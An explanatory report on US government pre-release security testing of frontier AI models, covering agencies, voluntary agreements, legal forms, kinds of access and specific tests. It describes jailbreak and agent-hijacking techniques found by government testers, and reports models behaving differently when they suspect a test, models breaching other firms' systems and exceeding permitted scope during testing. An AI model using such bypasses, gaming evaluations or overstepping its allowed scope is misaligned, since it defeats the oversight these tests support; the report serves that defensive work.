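# US government security testing of frontier AI models before release: cooperation with developers, costs and liability

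## The agencies, the companies and how they came to work together

US federal agencies test some of the most capable AI models for national security risks before their developers release them. The tests assess whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Companies take part under individual agreements with the Commerce Department and, since August 2026, under a White House framework. The government describes both the agreements and the framework as voluntary.

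Neither the developer nor the government can judge the security risk of a new model alone. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, knows how it trained the model, what its staff have seen the model do, and which requests the model refuses. It does not know which networks a foreign intelligence service is currently probing, or which flaws in common software the government has found and kept secret. The National Security Agency may well know both. But much of that knowledge is classified, so the agency cannot just give the developer a list of things to check, and it cannot run the checks itself without access to the model. For example, MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic confirmed in spring 2026 that it had been talking with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

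### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a cyber evaluation, for example, testers might build a small network with no internet connection, leave a known flaw in one of its machines, give the model a command line, and tell it to read a file it has no permission to open. They run the task many times and count the successes, because a model that gets the file in forty runs out of fifty is much more reliable at the task than one that gets it in two. Testers also want to know how much human help the model needed.

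Developers add safeguards to keep people from misusing a model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests, or filters that block dangerous answers. If the model refuses to attack a test network, the testers learn about its safeguards but not its skill, and a determined user may later find a way around the refusal. Testers may therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy from which the developer has removed some refusals and filters.

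Pre-release access is the government's use of a model before the developer releases it to others. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks, then release it in stages, first to a few trusted partners and later for sale to everyone. Trusted partners are organisations such as power companies or banks, which get the model early so that they can repair their own systems. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, the government gets access before the trusted partners do. The order does not cover the developer's internal use.

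### The Commerce Department's testing center

The federal body with the longest record of testing frontier models is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The center has had three names in three years, including the US AI Safety Institute, the name under which the Biden administration announced it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025.

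People disagreed about how much that first renaming changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because it promised both national security standards and no limits on innovators. Later events partly supported both views. The center kept testing models from the same two companies, but it also renegotiated its agreements with them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

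The center's third name reflects a change in vocabulary more than in policy. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". By 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its current documents use "SI" in place of "AI".

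According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for security holes and covert behaviour, and has examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the center can test it without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. In May 2026 the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, including some of models still unreleased at the time.

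The center's position has since weakened. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government also hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November that covers both departures.

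### How the arrangement took shape

The main events run as follows.

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on safe and trustworthy AI, some of whose tasks resemble those in the 2026 order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.
- August 2024: the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release.
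- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order, but the two agreements outlived it.
- May 2026: CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days; earlier drafts had set 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
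- 3 August 2026: the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the order, and declined to disclose what was in it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes.
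- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI.

The framework was still secret in the autumn. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the end of October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give the nonprofit key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

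### The security agencies and the White House

Until June 2026, a developer that wanted its model tested dealt mainly with the Commerce Department. The executive order brought in several more powerful bodies. Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, singled out the National Security Agency and the Treasury as the ones it had given central roles.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based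 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. The order requires the director to consult colleagues, including the National Cyber Director, but they all work for the government, so this doesn't answer the objection.

A developer may therefore face two federal testers, the Commerce center for unclassified evaluations and the NSA for classified ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the two fit together. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests continuity, but Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who gets to review the most powerful models.

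The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal agencies against hackers and can issue binding directives to them. It also helps the operators of critical infrastructure. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Much of CISA's interest in early access is therefore on behalf of people who would have to patch their systems before attackers used the same model against them.

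Surprisingly, the order lists the Treasury first among the three departments that design the framework, ahead of Defense and Homeland Security. It also puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order gives no reason for the choice, but it may be that the Treasury already works with banks on cybersecurity. In August the White House launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. The Next Web described the framework as a companion to it, with Gold Eagle used to find vulnerabilities and the framework used to decide which models need review.

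The order gives Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director in the White House, a consulting role, but he seems to have more influence than that. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, around April 2026 to co-manage the Commerce center, and that the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to the two men. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

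Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. If the accounts are right, an agency that NIST describes as part of a standards body now answers, at least informally, to the president's staff. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which could easily happen even if the critics are right.

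Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the newest body, the Super Intelligence Force. He earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) adds, among others, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump assigned it to coordinate the federal effort on AI and consult groups ranging from religious organisations to AI companies, but his announcement did not give it the task of testing models.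 By November the White House was describing the Force as formally established.

### The companies

By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had announced testing agreements with the center. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists company signatories to the September accord from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That list omits Microsoft and includes Meta and Nvidia, which had not announced testing agreements by May, so a company's signature on the accord is not evidence that the government has tested its models.

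According to the Congressional Research Service, a company that gives the government access to an unreleased model would likely gain closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies, but could face more probing questions about how it designed the model, what data it used for training, and what its own testers found. Hackers could also target the files that agencies build up in the process. At least one developer, OpenAI, had asked policymakers by August 2026 to give the center more money and support. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that sees little benefit can stay away, which the Congressional Research Service counts among the scheme's possible gaps.

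### Testing, delay and harm

Arguments about what this cooperation costs tend to run three questions together, and the answer to one settles very little about the others.

One question is who pays for the testing, which takes skilled staff, computing power and secure rooms. The Commerce center has an allocation of $10 million a year for all its work, and the June order relies on money that Congress had already appropriated. Someone else has to supply whatever the agencies cannot cover, or the test does not happen.

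Even if a test is free to the developer, the delay could be expensive if a finished model goes unsold for 30 days while a rival releases its own. Customers also have to wait, but the delay helps others, such as a utility that gets time to repair its systems before the model goes on general sale.

Another question is who pays when a model causes harm. A model can do damage either after release, if a criminal uses it, or during the test itself. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

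Suppose a developer gives the government a new model to test in March. Federal staff test it at public expense and find nothing alarming, and the release is delayed by three weeks. In June, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. The public funding of the test and the developer's delay do not determine whether the hospital can recover its losses from the developer, the government or anyone else.

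## What the testing agreements contain

In the hospital example, the answer would depend partly on what the developer and the government had promised each other before the test. Five developers have testing agreements with the Commerce center, but neither side appears to have published any of them. Outsiders know about the agreements mainly from two short NIST announcements and a few company blog posts.

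### The announcements of 2024 and 2026

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding covering each company's "major new models". The companies and the institute would also work out together how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the deal more narrowly, as one for "pre-release testing of our future models".

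No outsider knows who decides which models are major. A developer might release a smaller, cheaper version of a model the center has already tested, or build a new product around an old model, and either could bring new risks. OpenAI seems to have understood the original agreement as one about models. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the center on the security of a product as an expansion of the partnership.

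NIST announced the other three agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the same outline as in 2024, with more detail about the testing. Developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts the center convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

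The agreements' stated purposes have also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about safe and trustworthy AI, but in 2026 it wrote that the agreements would help the government understand what AI can do and "the state of international AI competition". Officials may therefore also use the results of the center's tests for dangerous abilities to judge how American developers compare with foreign ones.

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have said which terms changed when the center renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The subject of the tests seems to have stayed much the same, since Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the center's core function as largely unchanged. The British role is less clear, because NIST did not mention the UK institute in its May announcement and Microsoft signed a separate agreement with that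 institute on the same day.

Microsoft's own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, reads more like a research plan than a promise to submit models. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial assessments, in which testers look for misuse and unexpected failures. They want to make these tests more systematic so that other teams can repeat them. Microsoft wrote that it would work with the two governments to test its frontier models, but it gave no timetable and did not say that every model would go to the center before release.

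Outsiders do not know many basic terms of the agreements, such as whether a developer must tell the center about a new model before releasing it, how many days the testers get, or which version of the model they receive. They also do not know how long an agreement lasts, what happens to the test data if the developer pulls out, who pays for computing, or who is responsible for damage during the test. NIST has not mentioned any power to block or postpone a release in its announcements, and it probably would have if the center had obtained one.

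These agreements are separate from the White House framework and the September accord. The White House planned to reveal the framework's terms only to a select group of companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Trump posted the signed two-page accord online, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord calls for internal controls, a team at each company to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but it does not require anyone to hand a model to the government. The six companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

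### Legal forms

Whether a developer could simply refuse to hand over its next model depends partly on the legal form of its agreement.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Usually neither can sue if the other fails to do it. To decide whether a particular memorandum is binding, an American court would look beyond its title and ask whether both sides meant to bind themselves, whether each gave something in return for the other's promise, and whether the official who signed had authority to commit the government. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements", which is the normal reading of the term. But a memorandum can contain one or two binding clauses, such as a promise to keep trade secrets, and outsiders cannot rule that out without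 seeing the text.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party to do specified research together. Congress authorised CRADAs in the 1980s to help companies use federal research. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay its partner. The parties can agree in advance who will own any inventions. A CRADA binds both sides, although many let either side leave on written notice.

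The center signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computing, and NIST used the term in the headline of its announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Less than six weeks later, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without using the term, which is weak evidence that those agreements take some other form.

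A procurement contract, under which the government buys something, binds both sides, and a company can sue the government over an unpaid bill. The government can usually end the contract at any time if it pays for the work already done, but the seller has no such right. This form fits testing agreements badly because the center is not buying the model. It would better suit an agency that wants a model for its own work. The NSA, for example, had used Anthropic's Mythos by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), but an agency can use a model without an agreement to test it.

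An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement outside the usual government purchasing rules. Congress lets certain agencies, most prominently the Defense Department, sign them for purposes such as research and prototypes, and the parties write most of the terms. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so this form might suit its classified tests of AI models, but no such agreement is publicly known.

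| Form | Whom it binds | What a party can enforce | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually neither side | Usually nothing, except any clause that both sides meant to be binding | It stops cooperating |
| CRADA | The federal laboratory and its partner | The promises in the agreement, including those on inventions | Often by written notice |
| Procurement contract | The agency and the seller | Delivery and payment | The agency can usually end it at will; the seller generally cannot |
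| Other transaction agreement | The agency and the company | Whatever terms they have negotiated | Under the exit terms they have negotiated |

Only the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements are publicly known to be memoranda of understanding (MOUs). NIST described them that way in 2024, and in May 2026 a spokesperson said that both partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST referred to the other three only as agreements. They may well be MOUs too, since NIST presented them as building on the earlier ones, but it has not said so.

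If all five are ordinary memoranda, a developer can withhold its next model without breaching a contract, though it would risk its standing with the government, which might worry it more than a lawsuit. Anthropic has already held a model back in Britain, where cooperation is also voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK institute would receive Claude Mythos 5.1 only later. The institute could still find problems then, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

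The government is not bound either, so a developer with an ordinary memorandum could not force the center to test its model by a certain date, or at all. This could be a drawback for a company that wants to tell customers that the government has examined its model. The White House has still sought more participants. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 it was urging Meta, which had not yet signed, to submit its models.

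### Kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean anything from using it through a customer account to having a copy of it. Deeper access lets testers learn more but also increases the risk to the developer.

**Ordinary interface.** The testers use the same website or API as customers and see only what a customer would see. This is enough to check whether a criminal with a subscription could get past the safeguards, but it is a poor way to measure the model's skill. The developer risks little beyond news of its product getting out early. The restrictions on ordinary accounts can hinder testing. OpenAI normally bans users who keep attacking its safeguards, so it switched the bans off for the UK testers.

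People with only this kind of access also struggle to check a developer's own results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic had reported, partly because some depended on the company's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. Simula's CAISS is unrelated to the American CAISI.

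**Reduced-safeguard version.** A filter is a separate program that reads requests or answers, so a developer can switch it off without changing the model. Refusals learned in training are part of the model, so to remove them the developer has to supply a different variant, which developers call "helpful-only". A tester needs to know which of these safeguards are missing. SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release with the biological content filters disabled. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* rated the model highly capable on all of the group's biology benchmarks.

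Anthropic gave the American and British testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The company explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected version also served as a baseline for the model's answers. An attack that gets past the filters but leaves the model giving confused answers is less dangerous than the refusal rate alone would suggest.

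The danger for the developer is that someone steals or misuses the version without safeguards. Some developers already accept a similar danger in their commercial releases. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. A tester who tried only Fable 5 would learn little about what a partner could do with Mythos 5, so a test report has to specify the model's form as well as its name.

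**Internal reasoning and logs.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. Testers who can read it may learn why an attack failed or whether the model suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good behavior does not show that it is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also cautions in the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

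Records from the safeguards can be just as useful. OpenAI let the UK testers read the reasoning of the separate models it uses to monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the programs that judge whether a request or answer is harmful. The scores show testers how close an attempt came to succeeding, while an ordinary user would see only a refusal. Sharing these records reveals how the developer's defences work, and a rival that obtained the reasoning could use it to train a competing model.

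Such access makes an attack easier for testers than it would be for a criminal. OpenAI said the British testers found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. A member of the public may therefore be unable to repeat an attack that succeeds in such a test. But criminals have more time than a test allows, and some defences may leak, so a developer would be unwise to ignore the results.

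A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a developer adjusts during training and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help, retrain it, or study what happens inside it as it runs. With the weights, testers could find out, for instance, how easily a thief could remove the safeguards. Sharing them is risky for the developer because a single leak could give the whole model to competitors or foreign governments. Neither NIST's announcements nor the accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft mention a developer handing over weights.

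Under a CRADA, the center and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate a model when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. For example, a developer might keep its weights and the government its questions, while software tests the model on the questions and releases only the results that both have agreed to share. NIST described this work as research, so the agreement doesn't show that the center already tests frontier models this way.

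**Classified environments.** In a secure government facility, testers can ask a model questions that are themselves secret, such as whether it knows a particular step in the design of a weapon. They can also compare its answers with intelligence that no company has. If the testers report that the model gives dangerous answers about a subject but cannot reveal the questions, the developer may have to act on a warning it cannot fully check, and its engineers have to guess what to fix. NIST has not explained how a model gets into such an environment or who controls the copy there.

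One way around this is to build the secret knowledge into a tool that a company can use. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, built a classifier to detect attempts to misuse the company's models for nuclear purposes. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the classifier was already running on conversations with Claude, and early data suggested it worked well. The company planned to share the approach with other developers.

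### One test from scoping to report

The center's 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent are among the best documented under any of these agreements, although most of the detail comes from OpenAI. ChatGPT Agent could operate a computer for a user, including on websites where the user had logged in.

The two sides first agree on the question a test should answer, which here was whether an attacker could defeat the product's security. For a test of biological knowledge, they would have to choose which tasks count as dangerous and what to compare the model with, such as a student with a search engine. They also need to agree on what is off limits to the testers and the model. After a UK test in July 2026 in which models went beyond the permitted scope, OpenAI called for stop conditions and clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

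The developer then sets up access. OpenAI gave the center early access to ChatGPT Agent, which the team used to learn how the system fit together before later attacking the released version. For a capability test, the team would also decide at this stage how many attempts to allow, which tools the model may use and how much human help to give.

The testers found two previously unreported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought both were useless, because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find its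 weaknesses.

The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how precise that figure is. The uncertainty hardly matters for a security flaw, because an attacker who fails can often try again. It would matter much more when comparing two models' skill, because a difference between 50% and 60% might be luck if each model had only ten attempts.

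The testers reported the attacks to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. But the product was already on sale when the center attacked it, so the center's early access had not prevented the release of a vulnerable version. OpenAI did not disclose how long the flaws had been exploitable or whether anyone else had found them.

Public reporting was the last step. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their own tests on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September, with three paragraphs that confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. In effect, the companies wrote the public record of a government test. That record may still be accurate, and OpenAI's account of the flaws is not very flattering to the company, but companies have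 less reason to describe flaws they could not fix.

### Other tests on record

The two governments worked with Anthropic to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and stop jailbreaks, requests worded or disguised so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. The testers examined several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also developed a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response, because patching only that attack would not have stopped similar ones.

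The testers later built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, and used one to make a weaker jailbreak universal and effective. Anthropic gave no success rates and did not separate the American findings from the British ones. Its account is good evidence that government testers found faults the company had missed, but it does not show how much the American center contributed.

OpenAI's testing with the UK institute is an example of a longer collaboration. The institute began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack.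 They also set off so many warnings in the process that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

UK AISI gives two purposes for such work: to help governments understand AI's risks, and to help developers make their systems more secure. Repeatedly attacking a system and repairing it serves the second purpose very well, but it is less useful for the first because the developer may have changed the system by the time officials have a result. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model will be at release has to test a version close to the final one, which leaves the developer little time for repairs.

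Since then, much of the public detail about pre-release tests has come from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its test results. Developers often mention outside testers in these cards, but the testers can be private groups. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that test results from METR, an independent AI evaluator, were consistent with its own view of how far its models were speeding up AI research. In the same card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

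The cyber results in these cards are the closest public equivalent to the information the NSA and the Commerce center want. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. *Section 3*, hugobowne's digest of the card's cyber results, reports that outside testers found before release that it was the first model to complete a private cyber range, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses such as outdated software. The digest credits unnamed "external partners", who may or may not have included government testers.

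The same digest gives an example of how much a test's design can affect its result. In an exercise on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview gained full code execution, the ability to run its own program on the target, in 72.4% of attempts. When the testers removed the two flaws that models exploited most often, the figure fell to 4.4%. Counting partial successes, the model still succeeded in 85.2% of attempts, against 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Officials need a description of the flaws available to the model to interpret either full-execution figure, because 4.4% alone might suggest that the model is fairly harmless and 72.4% alone that it could break into almost anything.

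Developers also test their own models extensively. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about a month of continuous work for 1,000 chips. The center would struggle to match such a search, so its main contribution is probably secret knowledge and specialists who think of attacks that the company has not tried.

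NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, compared with these few public cases. If they all took place under the agreements, that is roughly two a month since August 2024. NIST did not define an evaluation, so one model might account for several if the center tested its cyber skills, biological knowledge and safeguards separately. The count gives an idea of how active the center was, but not of how many models it examined, how deeply, or how often developers made changes as a result. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News, and by November it still had not resumed.

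## How voluntary the federal review is

A developer with an ordinary memorandum can legally withhold a model from the Commerce center, and Executive Order 14409 also describes its review as voluntary. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic, and the company had to withdraw two models. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Critics have since said that the review is in effect a licensing system.

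### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a test of AI models' hacking skill and a framework through which developers could share models with the government.

The test is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The order gives no figure for the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer probably cannot run it in advance, although the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

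Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold, and the NSA's director decides. The designation does not oblige the developer to do anything, and it does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* called this 30 days of pre-public access. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. Under these terms, if a developer planned to give a model to some power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September and the public might wait until December.

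The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order does not specify who prevails if they disagree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. The public might not learn of such a choice, because the order does not require anyone to publish the list of partners.

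Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that section 3 is not a source of such a power, though Defense One read the clause as barring agencies from imposing such a requirement. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thought an agency had turned the framework into a licence could therefore not sue on the basis of the clause alone, and would have to show that the agency had broken some other law.

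Developers were able to bargain over the order before Trump signed it. After the industry complained of overregulation, the White House dropped the earlier version, which included 90 days of access, two weeks before the signing.

### The framework finished in August

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Stanciuc (2026) described the result in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* as cybersecurity assessments that developers could decline, and reported that talks on the next steps were under way. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

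*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September the largest companies had read the review framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A company cannot really volunteer for terms it has not seen. Large developers can plan releases around the review, while smaller ones have to guess whether their models are covered.

In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some things outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also cannot check whether the framework keeps to the order's 30 days.

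### What would make it voluntary

Participation in the federal review is voluntary if a developer that declines loses only the benefits of taking part, such as advice from the testers.

A licence is permission that the law requires. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the government can punish a company that sells one without approval. A licensing system normally has published criteria and ways to apply and appeal.

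The government can also make testing a condition of its contracts. If the Pentagon bought only models that the NSA had tested, a developer could refuse the test and still sell to everyone else, but it would lose the Pentagon as a customer. The more a developer needed that sale, the less free it would be to refuse.

Informal pressure is harder to recognise because neither side has to write it down. An official makes a request that no law backs, and the company agrees for fear of what the government might do to it in another matter. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. The ruling would help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled.

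### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the government directed it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic told customers that it was disabling both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the directive was a letter from Lutnick, and the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges.

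The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

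Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never one nearly this broad.

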